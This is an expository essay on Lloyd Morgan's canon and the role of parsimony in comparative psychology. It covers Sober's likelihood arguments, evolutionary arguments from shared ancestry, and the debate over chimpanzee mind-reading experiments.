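A higher prior would help the canon most, because priors decide which explanation is more probable when the likelihoods are equal. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher priors as a general rule. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, a circle is simpler than an ellipse, but it is also a special kind of ellipse, so the hypothesis that a planet moves in a circle can't be more probable than the hypothesis that it moves in an ellipse.

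Sober says he does not "think much of" this route and ranks it third at best, behind the other two, again because priors need evidence. A psychologist who knew that few species read minds, and that many more only learn by association, could justifiably give mind-reading a low prior. But the canon is meant for psychologists who do not yet know this. Morgan looked to evolution for a justification. The alternative is to assume without justification that lower explanations have higher priors, which Sober, quoting Bertrand Russell, says has the advantages of "theft over honest toil".

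There is one exception. If one hypothesis is A and another is both A and B, the first can't be less probable than the second, whatever we observe. For example, "this jay learns by association" can't be less probable than "this jay learns by association and also reads minds".

This does not prove the canon. Suppose you are 95% sure that the jay learns by association, and 60% sure that it both learns by association and reads minds. The shorter claim is more probable, as it has to be. But the canon recommends the claim that the jay learns by association and does not read minds, or something close to it. The probability of that claim is only 95% − 60% = 35%, which is lower than the 60% probability that the jay does both.

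Sober therefore distinguishes two versions of Ockham's razor for cases where the evidence for A gives no reason to think that B is either true or false. Under the razor of silence, we don't assert B, while under the razor of denial, we assert that B is false. Only the razor of silence follows from the rule about A and A-and-B, because someone who leaves B out makes a weaker claim and so is less likely to be wrong. Denying B adds a new claim, which needs its own support.

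In his 2026 encyclopedia entry, Sober finds the razor of silence in John Stuart Mill, who thought it pointless to explain an event by A and B when A is enough, and in the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that inner states add nothing to the relation between stimulus and response but did not deny that they exist. Sober thinks Morgan's own canon was a razor of denial, since it required psychologists to conclude that the higher faculty was absent.

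Denying a claim without specific evidence against it can be reasonable if you have a well-founded prior. You would be right to believe that your new neighbour doesn't keep a tiger, even if you knew nothing about him, because you know that hardly anybody keeps tigers. Without comparable knowledge about minds, a psychologist whose results fit both explanations of the jay's behaviour can decline to say that it reads minds, but has no grounds for saying that it doesn't.

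### Which explanation is the simpler one?

All three routes assume that we can tell which hypothesis is simpler. For the jay that moves its hidden food, the answer depends on what we measure. If we count processes, association is simpler, because everyone agrees that jays learn by association, and mind-reading would be an additional process. Association is also less sophisticated, since a link between two events is more basic than a representation of what another bird has seen.

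Mind-reading is the simpler explanation if we count assumptions about past learning. The associative explanation assumes that the jay has lost food when other birds were around. If the jay doesn't move food it hid behind a screen, the explanation must also assume that it has had the chance to learn that screens make a difference. A jay that understands what others can see may need much less experience, and Voudouris reports that some psychologists have therefore regarded theory of mind as the simpler explanation. It may be more elegant too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which concerns how few and how concise a theory's basic principles are, from the number of kinds of things the theory postulates. "It moves food that others saw it hide" is a concise principle, but it postulates an additional kind of mental state.

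Psychologists run into these conflicts in practice. In 2020, Annette Fayet and two colleagues reported that two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, had apparently scratched themselves with sticks, and proposed that the birds were using tools. Critics offered what they considered simpler explanations, such as that a puffin might have been playing with a stick, or carrying it to a nest, and scratched itself by accident. Many water birds play with objects, and tool use is rare among animals. Others argued that tool use was the simpler explanation, because a bird that builds nests already has the fine control and grasp of materials that tool use requires. Voudouris, who discusses the case, lists nine measures of simplicity that psychologists have used, including how common a process is among animals, how long ago it evolved and how much energy it uses.

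A conflict between measures of simplicity would not matter if we knew how to weigh one against another. Akaike's theorem provides a way to calculate how much better a model must fit to justify an extra parameter. Nobody has a comparable rule for weighing an extra mental process against three extra assumptions about what a bird has learned.

The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich, in a 2014 paper published under the name Meketa, argued that this problem undermines any general preference for simple minds. Until psychologists agree on how to divide the mind into separate processes, they can't count the processes or rank them by simplicity. She also found circular reasoning in one popular defence of association, which Voudouris describes. The defence is that associative learning is the safer assumption because it is so widespread. But psychologists believe it is so widespread partly because they have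 accepted it whenever it could explain what an animal did, so the defence relies partly on the preference it is supposed to justify. The reasoning may not be entirely circular, since experiments can show, without anyone assuming it, that an animal learns by association. But showing that an animal has this ability doesn't show that the ability produced some other behaviour.

### Can particular claims about simplicity be rescued?

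Mike Dacey, in *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016), accepts that psychologists make many different claims about parsimony, that each is hard to justify, and that there is no systematic way to choose between them when they conflict. His solution, which builds on Sober's work, is to treat each one as a claim that some model is more plausible given what we already know. On this reading, the critics who called accidental scratching simpler were saying that birds often play and seldom use tools, and their opponents were saying that puffins already have most of the abilities that tool use requires. Both claims can be true, and psychologists can ask how strongly each one bears on what the two puffins were doing.

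This makes arguments from parsimony respectable, but only by basing them on facts about birds' play, nests and tools. Once those facts are known, calling one explanation simpler adds nothing. The approach also works case by case, so it can't restore a general rule in favour of lower explanations. Halina describes a modest use of the canon that fits this approach. If researchers already know that a species is capable of a certain kind of associative learning, they have a good reason to rule that out before crediting the animal with something more sophisticated. That reason comes from what they know about the species, so it would apply equally to a sophisticated ability they had already established.

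Voudouris thinks simplicity should not influence which hypothesis psychologists accept, but that it can help them think of new ones. Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner used simplicity this way in 2023 to study food-hiding birds such as jays. Many researchers had explained the birds' behaviour by episodic memory, the ability to relive past events. Brea and colleagues built one computer model that replays stored memories of earlier visits to a hiding place, and another that only adjusts its preference for each place according to whether food was still there last time. Both models could account for the results of 28 experiments. The search for a simpler explanation produced a serious rival to episodic memory, but it did not provide a reason to believe that rival.

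Even this use of simplicity has a drawback. In *Simplicity and Cognitive Modeling* (2017), Mikhalevich argues that preferring simple models leads researchers to develop and refine them at the expense of models that seem more complex. Experimenters then design their tests to rule out the simple models. A higher explanation that researchers have developed in less detail makes vaguer predictions, so the evidence is less likely to favour it.

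## Does evolution favour the lower explanation?

Sober objects to giving higher explanations a low prior without evidence, and evolution is an obvious place to look for that evidence. Animals inherited their minds, so ancestry and natural selection should bear on which mental capacities they have. However, Clatterbuck (2018) observes in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* that evolutionary theory does not lead to a single expectation about those capacities. Darwin concluded that humans and the higher animals do not differ fundamentally in their mental faculties, while Morgan based his canon on the same theory.

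### De Waal's argument from shared ancestry

Biologists reconstructing the family tree of species often use a rule called cladistic parsimony, which prefers the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, illustrates it with sparrows, robins and crocodiles. Suppose their distant ancestor had no wings. If the two birds are each other's closest relatives, wings could have evolved just once. If robins were more closely related to crocodiles than to sparrows, at least two changes must have occurred, such as wings evolving once in sparrows and again in robins. The rule therefore groups the two birds together.

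De Waal applied the same reasoning to minds in 1991 and 1999. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. Chimpanzees may feel empathy too, or they may have some other mechanism. For example, a mother might have learned that an infant stops screaming when she holds it. Suppose a remote ancestor of both species had neither mechanism and did not comfort its young. If both species now act from empathy, one change is enough, because empathy could have evolved in a later common ancestor. If chimpanzees use the other mechanism, at least two changes were needed. By this measure the higher explanation is more parsimonious, and Sober agrees with de Waal about the count.

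The count gives this result only if the behaviour is homologous, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Some ants raid other nests and put the captured workers to use, which biologists have called slave-making. But slavery arose separately in ants and humans, so parsimony gives no reason to think that ants have a slave-owner's motives. Sober sees this as a point in favour of de Waal's method, because the method explains why the inference is implausible.

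The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a less obvious case. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and they do not go back for worms that will have gone off. Cuttlefish also seem to remember what they ate, where and when, although their ancestors separated from those of birds more than 550 million years ago. If both animals have this kind of memory, it may well have evolved twice, because both live where the food supply fluctuates. Facing the same problem is a reason to expect similar abilities, but those abilities may work differently, just as birds and bats both fly although only the bat's wing consists of extended fingers.

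Known differences between brains can also remove the advantage in parsimony. Suppose human empathy depends on one kind of brain state, and a different kind leads chimpanzees to comfort their young. Two changes in the brain are then necessary whether or not the chimpanzee's brain state also produces empathy, so the hypotheses are equally parsimonious. Morgan had made a similar point in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* by imagining a chronometer that can reason. It knows only its own works, and it opens other timepieces to learn about theirs. It is willing to draw conclusions about other chronometers, but it declines to give an opinion about a kitchen clock, which has weights and a pendulum. Morgan was similarly reluctant to draw conclusions about insects, whose nervous systems differ greatly from ours, but he was more willing to infer that the minds of other vertebrates had evolved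 along similar lines to our own.

De Waal's count also assumes that the remote ancestor had neither empathy nor the other mechanism. If the ancestor already comforted its young by the other mechanism, chimpanzees may have kept that mechanism while humans acquired empathy. This requires one change, as does the hypothesis that both species have empathy. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) suggest a similar history for mind-reading. Humans and chimpanzees, they propose, inherited the same structures for generalising about behaviour, and our lineage may later have added a system for thinking about mental states.

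The same tie occurs whenever a higher capacity builds on a lower one. Sober considers the capacity to have beliefs about the world and the further capacity to have beliefs about what others believe. Humans have both. Whether chimpanzees have both or only the first, each capacity need have evolved only once. If they have only the first, the second evolved after the human line split off. Cladistic parsimony therefore favours neither hypothesis, whereas under the canon we should prefer the one on which chimpanzees have no beliefs about beliefs. Parsimony would favour the higher explanation if chimpanzees also did the things that humans do by thinking about other minds, but it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

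Clatterbuck mentions another way of counting that favours the lower explanation. Humans differ from other primates in language, social cognition, tool use and causal reasoning. A single momentous change in the human lineage could explain all these differences, whereas explaining them separately would require a change for each. Someone who counts evolutionary changes can therefore reach either conclusion, depending on whether they are explaining what humans and chimpanzees share or how they differ.

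### How much does kinship tell us?

Sober holds that fewer evolutionary changes count in a hypothesis's favour only if they go with a higher likelihood. For related species, he shows that they do under three assumptions:

- The trait is heritable, in the sense that a descendant is more likely to have it if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor did not.
- No change is certain or impossible.
- Lineages evolve independently once they have split.

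These assumptions are fairly weak. The first, for example, allows that most descendants of an ancestor with the trait have lost it. Under these assumptions, humans are more likely to have empathy if chimpanzees have it than if chimpanzees have the alternative mechanism. By the law of likelihood, human empathy is then evidence of chimpanzee empathy.

De Waal went further and claimed that the more parsimonious hypothesis is also more probable. Sober calls this dubious. He argued in papers from 2005 and 2012 that kinship raises the probability that chimpanzees share a human trait without necessarily making it high.

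A small model with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had some trait with probability 0.1. Suppose also that each lineage has since switched with probability 0.05, gaining the trait if the ancestor lacked it and losing it if the ancestor had it. Before we learn anything about humans, the probability that chimpanzees have the trait is

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

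The first term covers an ancestor that had the trait and passed it on, and the second an ancestor that lacked it and a chimpanzee lineage that gained it. The probability that both species have the trait is

0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0925.

The probability that humans have the trait is also 0.14, so learning that they have it raises the probability that chimpanzees do to 0.0925/0.14, or about 0.66. The table repeats the calculation for lineages that switch more often. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the hypothesis that chimpanzees have the trait.

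| Probability that a lineage switches | Chimpanzees have the trait, before we know about humans | After we learn that humans have it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1.04 |

In every row, the human trait is evidence that chimpanzees have the trait too, but only in the first row does this evidence make it more probable than not that they do. The number of changes each hypothesis requires is the same in every row, but the rate of change differs, and cladistic parsimony does not take that rate into account.

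In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) applies the same distinction to empathy. Human empathy makes it more likely that our common ancestor with chimpanzees felt empathy, but it does not show that either the ancestor or the chimpanzee is highly likely to have felt it.

De Waal added that his argument is strongest for close relatives. Sober shows that this follows if evolution proceeds at similar rates in different branches, because distant relatives have had longer to diverge. The rule can fail if the rates differ. If chimpanzees had changed much faster than gorillas since their lines split, gorillas might be the better guide to humans. Rapid change in the human line would weaken the inference from humans to every other species. Clatterbuck thinks that human cognitive capacities came to far surpass those of other animals in only about six million years. If so, the rates for at least some mental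 traits may be closer to those in the lower rows of the table than to those in the upper one.

Kinship is relevant only because it is a common cause, and other common causes can also make one case evidence about another. Two students may resemble each other because they had the same teacher, and if flu is spreading through your town, your having it is evidence that your neighbour has it too. Sober doubts that our own case is evidence about other minds when there is no common cause. We share no ancestors with creatures that evolved on another planet, so we would have to judge their minds by their behaviour alone. He thinks the same is arguably true of computers.

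### Morgan's argument from natural selection

Because Morgan interpreted animals' minds in the light of our own, he foresaw the objection that we should do so without reservation, and credit the dog at the gate with whatever we would be thinking in its place. He replied that evolution gives us reason to expect differences, and described three ways of comparing a dog's mind with a man's:

- By the "method of levels", the dog has the lowest faculty to the same degree as a man, has somewhat less of the next, and lacks the highest altogether.
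- By the "method of uniform reduction", the dog has every human faculty in the same proportions, but less of each.
- By the "method of variation", each faculty may be stronger or weaker than ours independently of the others, so the dog may surpass us in one and have little or none of another.

Morgan preferred the method of variation because natural selection should develop each faculty according to how much it helps a species in its conditions of life. He called this method the least anthropomorphic of the three, and therefore the hardest to apply.

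If faculties vary in this way, an animal may lack a higher one entirely. Morgan considered the objection that any faculty found in higher animals must exist in lower ones, at least in rudimentary form. He answered that this would follow only if higher faculties could not evolve from lower ones, which he was not prepared to accept. An animal might therefore be at a stage where higher faculties have not yet evolved. He concluded that we must not assume it has them until someone has shown good reason to.

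In 2000 Sober called this argument interesting but said it "does not work", and referred readers to his 1998 essay. As it stands, the argument shows only that an animal may lack a higher faculty, which is no evidence that it does lack one. Natural selection might equally have given the animal that faculty, and the method of variation does not show which outcome is more common.

Sober has since changed his mind. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reject the general view among philosophers that Morgan's argument is fatally flawed. They find two further premises in Morgan's thinking, that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. Their main aim is to show where the argument fits in Morgan's larger framework, not to defend the argument or the canon.

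These premises can close the gap. Suppose we want to know whether dogs reason or only learn by trial and error. By the first premise, a dog that reasons must also learn by trial and error, so the question is whether dogs also reason. By the second, reason would have evolved only if it helped in some way that trial and error could not. A dog that reasons should therefore sometimes do things that trial and error cannot explain. If we look for such behaviour and never find any, that is evidence that dogs do not reason.

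Likelihoods show how strong this evidence might be. Suppose an animal cannot pass certain tests by trial and error alone, and one that can reason would pass each test with probability 0.3 (an invented figure). The probability that a reasoning animal fails ten independent tests is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, whereas an animal that cannot reason is certain to fail them all. Ten failures therefore favour the absence of reason by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.028, or about 35 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally probable should now put the probability of reason below 3%. The failures support denying that the animal reasons, which is stronger than withholding judgement and fits Sober's view that Morgan's canon was a razor of denial.

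But if nobody has tested the animal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence favours neither hypothesis. A single failed test favours the absence of reason by only about 1.4 to 1, while a success would establish that the animal can reason, if the tests are as good as we have supposed. The argument supports the lower explanation only after someone has tested the animal, and those tests could have supported the higher explanation instead.

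Morgan's wording of the canon applies to single actions, and the argument does little to support the canon in those cases. Humans can reason but still learn many things by trial and error, such as how hard to push a stiff door. Even if dogs could reason, one of them might have learned to open a gate by accident. So the fact that trial and error can explain the trick is weak evidence at best that dogs do not reason. To apply the argument, we would need a record of what dogs do across many situations, including some where reasoning would have made a difference.

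It also depends on how well the tests suit the animal. If an animal that can reason has only a 0.05 probability of passing each test, perhaps because the laboratory frightens it or the task does not interest it, ten failures favour the absence of reason by less than 2 to 1. The failures must also be independent. If one cause, such as fear of the experimenter, explains all ten, they provide little more evidence than one failure would.

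The premise about advantage is also open to question. Povinelli and Steve Giambrone suggested that the human capacity to represent other minds may at first have changed behaviour little or not at all. Larger differences could have come later, once other abilities had developed on top of it. If this can happen, an animal may have a higher faculty that has not yet given it any noticeable advantage. Evolution also produces traits that bring no advantage of their own. Blood is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, and the colour itself need not help us. A higher faculty might similarly be a by-product of something else, such as a larger brain.

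Even an advantage may not produce new kinds of behaviour. A reasoning animal might solve the same problems as its rivals but take three attempts where they take thirty. Psychologists who recorded only whether it solved the problems would miss the difference. The second premise is more plausible if "advantage" includes speed and efficiency, but the tests must then measure these too.

### Are lower processes more common?

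Some defenders of the canon argue from how common different processes are. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested in 2012 that the canon makes sense because it favours processes already known to be widespread among animals over others that are probably much rarer. One widespread process is classical conditioning, through which Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a bell with food.

This is an argument about priors. Suppose association caused some kind of behaviour in nine out of ten species where psychologists have identified the cause. When they observe the behaviour in a new species, the prior odds favour association 9 to 1. If both explanations make the new observations equally probable, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and psychologists may reasonably consider association more probable. Unlike a bare appeal to simplicity, the argument offers evidence for the prior.

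It also offers the kind of reason that a default hypothesis needs. Scientists often call association the "null hypothesis", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the term takes its authority from statistics. In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is that chance and other extraneous factors can account for a difference in the data, and the design of the test justifies privileging it. Association is simply a rival explanation, so anyone who privileges it must give a reason, such as independent evidence that the species learns in this way.

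Whether the figure of nine in ten is good evidence depends on how psychologists arrived at it. Mikhalevich charges them with circularity, because they believe association is so widespread partly as a result of accepting it whenever it fits. Suppose psychologists have studied a kind of behaviour in 100 species. Experiments have identified association as the cause in 20 of them and something more sophisticated in 5. In the other 75, both explanations fit the results. Counting only the clear cases, association is the cause in 80% of species. If psychologists follow the canon and assign all the unclear cases to association, the figure rises to 95%. They cannot then use the extra 15 points to defend the canon. Even the 80% may mislead if decisive experiments are easier to design for some species than for others.

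In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick also raises doubts about the cases that association seemed to explain best. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that traditional models of associative learning cannot explain even the standard conditioning experiments, and that models in which animals process much richer information do better. If Gallistel is right, researchers have overestimated how much association explains, even in these cases.

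None of this shows that psychologists should ignore association. In her 2012 paper *Simple minds: A qualified defence of associative learning*, Cecilia Heyes argued that researchers too often overlook association as an explanation of complex behaviour. She also rejected the assumption that it is automatically better than rival explanations, so her position requires psychologists to test for it. Halina cites the paper in support of the modest, case-by-case use of the canon.

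The philosopher Peter Carruthers used a similar argument about metacognition in 2008. In a typical experiment, an animal can decline a difficult test for a smaller but certain reward. It might do so because it knows that it is unsure of the answer, or because it feels little inclination towards either answer, without representing its own state of mind. Carruthers argued that explanations of the second kind, which he called first-order, could account for the existing results, and that psychologists should therefore refuse to attribute metacognition to animals for now. He thought metacognition was probably rare, because it depends on already having first-order reasoning and makes extreme cognitive demands.

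Metacognition requires first-order reasoning, so it cannot be more common than first-order reasoning, but this does not show how much rarer it is. Reading a novel requires being able to read a sentence, yet in many countries most people who can read a sentence can also read a novel. The demands of metacognition are a better reason to think it rare, but Fitzpatrick replies that it is too early in the research to know how widespread it is. It might be common if it gives animals a large enough advantage.

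How often a capacity evolves is hard to guess, even when we know a good deal about it. Clatterbuck compares two traits that arose in humans within the past 15,000 years, blue eyes, which arose only once, and the ability of adults to digest milk, which arose many times. She uses this comparison to question whether human language depends on one very rare mutation, since an improbable mutation can happen repeatedly in a large population under strong selection. The same doubt applies to metacognition, because its complexity makes it less likely to evolve in any one lineage, but many lineages might have benefited from it.

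Fitzpatrick points out that even if Carruthers is right that metacognition is rare, the argument loses its force for our close relatives, because humans have metacognition. The model of ancestors and descendants shows why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that our common ancestor with chimpanzees had metacognition with probability 0.01, that a lineage without it gains it with probability 0.01, and that a lineage with it loses it with probability 0.05. The probability that chimpanzees have metacognition is about 0.02 before we consider humans, and about 0.47 once we take into account that humans have it. Because the capacity so rarely evolves, its presence in humans is strong evidence that the ancestor already had it.

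The fact that humans have metacognition is hardly evidence that fruit flies do, because our common ancestor is so remote. Fitzpatrick also thinks metacognition is probably too demanding for so small a brain, so a low prior is reasonable. He accepts that facts about an animal's brain, way of life and relatives can justify preferring a lower explanation of its behaviour. But these facts differ between species, so the priors should too. The canon favours the lower explanation for chimpanzees and flies alike, and Fitzpatrick regards this as a reason to reject it.

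## How were rival explanations of chimpanzee behaviour told apart?

Chimpanzees' kinship with humans makes it more likely that they read minds, but it does not settle whether they do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and researchers have run experiments and argued about the results ever since.

The lower explanation in this dispute is usually behaviour-reading, predicting what others will do from observable cues without representing their mental states. A driver is behaviour-reading if he brakes when a ball rolls into the road because children tend to run after balls. Both sides accept that chimpanzees form concepts and expectations, but they disagree about whether any of these concern what others see, know or believe.

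### Competing for food

Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, made pairs of chimpanzees compete for two pieces of food. One chimpanzee in each pair was dominant and took almost any food it could see and reach. Ten chimpanzees took part, nine of them as subordinates, in 27 pairs. In the main experiments, one piece of food lay in the open and a barrier hid the other from the dominant but not from the subordinate. Subordinates quite often got the hidden piece. They might have just been avoiding whichever piece the dominant was walking towards, so in some trials the experimenters gave them a small head start, which forced them to choose before the dominant came in. They still tended to go for the hidden piece.

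Subordinates no longer preferred the food behind the barrier when the barrier was transparent. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) then tested whether chimpanzees are sensitive to what others know, as well as what they see. Subordinates were more willing to go for food if the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it, or if a different dominant had watched.

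Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to replicate the barrier results in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. Subordinates again got more of the hidden food, but that could happen because the dominant took the visible piece and left. The subordinates' first choices were more telling, and these showed no consistent preference. Even the subordinates that tended to approach the hidden food first did not distinguish barriers that blocked the dominant's view from barriers that did not.

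Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Two experimenters on Hare's team had agreed, without video, on which way a subordinate was heading when it was about halfway to the food. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli noticed that their own chimpanzees often walked straight over a piece of food without taking it, so they counted only reaching and touching. Subordinates in another group of chimpanzees later targeted the hidden food, which makes the original result harder to dismiss as a fluke.

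In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others* (Melis, Call and Tomasello, 2006), chimpanzees competed for food with a woman in a booth. The food was on either side of her, and she could pull it out of reach. The chimpanzees could approach either side unseen, but then had to reach through a tunnel, and they preferred an opaque tunnel to a clear one. In a second experiment, both tunnels were clear and the woman was looking away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when it opened. The chimpanzees preferred the silent one.

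### Both sides claim simplicity

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk propose that chimpanzees sort behaviour into abstract categories, such as "threat display", and learn what usually follows each one. A subordinate could then avoid food that a dominant was facing when someone hid it, without any idea that the dominant saw it. A subordinate that did understand seeing would need the same information, because it could work out what the dominant saw only from the dominant's position and the direction it faced. It would also have a representation of seeing, but Povinelli and Vonk conclude that this addition explains nothing in the existing data. Philosophers call the difficulty of separating the two accounts the logical problem. Better controls do not remove it, because each one gives the chimpanzee another observable cue.

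Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, conclude that chimpanzees do understand what others see. A separate behavioural rule can explain each result, but these rules are ad hoc, and there is rarely evidence that the apes had the experiences needed to learn them. The single hypothesis that the apes understand seeing explains the results with the opaque barrier, the transparent barrier and the clear tunnel.

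Sober observes that both pairs of psychologists use Ockham's razor. Povinelli and Vonk count the kinds of representation in the chimpanzee's mind, while Tomasello and Call count the separate rules that psychologists need to explain its behaviour.

Sober compared these counts by turning them into adjustable parameters. His mind-reading model has two parameters, the probability that a subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant saw it and the probability if it believes the dominant did not. His behaviour-reading model has six, with a pair for opaque barriers, a pair for transparent ones and a pair for whether the dominant was present when the experimenter hid the food. The behaviour-reading model gets a better Akaike score only if its log-likelihood exceeds the mind-reading model's by more than four.

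The figure of six depends on giving the behaviour-reader a separate rule for each situation. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, points to an alternative from the philosopher Robert Lurz, in which the chimpanzee has a single concept of a direct line of gaze. A rock, a turned back and an opaque barrier all block this line, so one rule covers all three. A behaviour-reader with this concept may need no more parameters than a mind-reader. Unification can therefore be a reason to prefer a behaviour-reading model as well as a mind-reading one.

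### One response or two

In *Ockham's Razors*, Sober instead asked when an inner state that nobody can observe would affect the data.

Suppose a chimpanzee faces the same choice of tunnels many times and takes the opaque one in 58% of trials. We could suppose that the situation leads to this choice with probability 0.58, and leave it at that. Or we could suppose that some inner state occurs in 60% of trials, and that the chimpanzee chooses the opaque tunnel with probability 0.9 when it is in that state and 0.1 when it isn't. (All these numbers are invented.) The probability of the choice is then

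0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The two models fit the data equally well, however many trials we run. We could also insert a second inner state between the first and the choice, such as a belief about the woman's mind that follows a belief about her behaviour, and choose the probabilities so that the total stayed at 0.58. With only one response to observe, we can't tell from the data how many inner states there are.

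Now suppose the chimpanzee also chooses between a noisy opening and a silent one, and the same inner state affects both choices in the same way. The probability that it makes both concealing choices is

0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49.

If the two choices were independent, the probability would be only 0.58² = 0.34. The table gives all four outcomes.

| Outcome | One inner state affects both choices | Choices are independent |
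|---|---|---|
| Opaque tunnel and silent opening | 49% | 34% |
| Opaque tunnel only | 9% | 24% |
| Silent opening only | 9% | 24% |
| Neither | 33% | 18% |

Suppose 100 trials turn out exactly as in the middle column. To compare the models, we multiply the number of trials with each outcome by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and add up the results:

49 ln(0.49/0.3364) + 18 ln(0.09/0.2436) + 33 ln(0.33/0.1764) ≈ 21.

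The model that links the choices needs one more parameter than the independent model, for the strength of the link. The Akaike score deducts one point for this parameter, and the linked model still scores about 20 points higher. It makes these data more than a billion times as probable as the independent model does.

Sober therefore proposed combining Melis's two experiments, so that a chimpanzee would choose between tunnels and immediately afterwards between a noisy and a silent way to the food. A chimpanzee that is thinking about what the woman can see should be more likely to then think about what she can hear. If it has instead learned two separate habits, its first choice should not help predict its second, as long as the conditions stay the same.

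The test would work only if the chimpanzees often failed. If they made the concealing choice 98% of the time on each task, they would make it on both in about 96% of trials if the choices were independent and 98% if they were perfectly linked. Andrews describes the preferences in Melis's experiments as overwhelming, so the tasks might need to be harder.

### What could the shared state be?

A link between the two choices would be evidence of a shared inner state, but that state might not represent a mental state. The chimpanzee might just be more alert in some trials than in others. The link could also appear without any changing inner state. If 60 of the 100 trials came from chimpanzees that made each concealing choice 90% of the time, and 40 came from chimpanzees that did so 10% of the time, the pooled data would match the middle column exactly, even though each animal's choices were independent.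 Experimenters could check for this by analysing each chimpanzee separately. To check for alertness, they could add a third task that requires attention but involves no competitor.

Andrews's objection is harder to answer. A chimpanzee might have the concept of detection, where detecting something means only responding to its presence. Litmus paper detects acid in this sense without having a mind. A chimpanzee that has got away with food when hidden behind a rock, and also when keeping quiet, could learn to avoid detection in general. It would then prefer both the opaque tunnel and the silent opening, and its choices would be linked in the same way as a mind-reader's.

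Andrews asks how much the difference between detecting and noticing matters. On a strict reading of the logical problem, a chimpanzee must represent mental states as mental. On a weaker reading, it need only group together behaviours that look different but come from the same mental state. Povinelli and the psychologist Derek Penn seemed to accept the weaker standard in 2007. Andrews rejects the sharp division between knowledge of behaviour and knowledge of minds, and holds that to know certain regularities in behaviour is to know about mental states.

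This may concede too much, because the two concepts can lead to different predictions. Litmus paper detects acid, but it cannot be mistaken about where the acid is. A chimpanzee that understands belief has reason to expect a misinformed competitor to search confidently in the wrong place, but one that considers only whether the competitor currently detects the food has no obvious reason to expect this.

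Clatterbuck considers how a concept of mental states would help a chimpanzee. In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015), she argues that Sober's use of model selection does not adequately answer the logical problem, but that model selection does yield an answer when applied to the models of behaviour that chimpanzees themselves use. A chimpanzee has to predict others' behaviour from limited experience, so it can overfit just as a statistician can.

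Suppose a young chimpanzee has met a dominant near food twelve times, twice in each of six kinds of situation. If the chimpanzee learns a separate rule for each kind, it has only two cases from which to estimate how often the dominant goes for the food. If the true figure is a half, that estimate will typically be off by about 35 percentage points. If the chimpanzee instead sorts the cases into six in which the dominant saw the food and six in which it did not, the typical error falls to about 20 points. Mind-reading can therefore do something a collection of separate rules cannot, which is what Povinelli and Vonk had asked its defenders to show.

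The advantage depends on the pooled situations really being alike, and a concept of detection would provide it too. This advantage could also lead natural selection to favour mind-reading, but that is different from evidence that chimpanzees have it.

### Must the sceptic's explanation pass tests too?

So far, the behaviour-reading hypothesis has fitted every positive result. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina (2015) replies, following Mayo, that data which fit a hypothesis support it only if the test would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it was. Suppose a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more reads 50 kilograms for a runner both before and after a marathon. The readings are good evidence that she has not lost five kilograms. They also fit the claim that she has not lost half a kilogram, but they are not good evidence for it, because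 the scale would not have registered so small a loss.

The mind-reading hypothesis predicted that the chimpanzees in Melis's experiments would prefer the opaque tunnel, a prediction that could have failed. The sceptics would have counted the lack of a preference as evidence for behaviour-reading, but they also found a behavioural rule to explain the preference. Halina compares them to a man who fires at a board and then draws a target around the holes.

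The law of likelihood supports part of this argument. Suppose the predicted preference has a probability of 0.9 if chimpanzees read minds, but only 0.5 if they follow some behavioural rule or other, because different rules would lead to different results. One success then favours mind-reading by a ratio of 1.8, and five independent successes favour it by a ratio of about 19. A sceptic can avoid this disadvantage by stating a particular rule before the experiment. If that rule also gives the result a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 1, and Halina's point about which hypothesis the experimenters set out to test does not change it.

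Halina also wants independent evidence for the sceptics' alternatives. There was such evidence for an early objection to Hare's experiments, that subordinates might avoid the visible food because the dominant had been free to approach it and had scared them off. Psychologists already knew how subordinates react to dominants. An unspecified set of innate rules has no such support. Heyes has proposed a more definite alternative, "submentalizing", in which general processes such as memory and attention produce behaviour that looks like mind-reading. In one experiment with ravens, for instance, seeing a competitor might have reminded the birds where the food was, and a barrier might have removed the reminder. Halina prefers this to vague behavioural rules, but notes that Heyes cites no studies showing that barriers affect ravens' memory this way.

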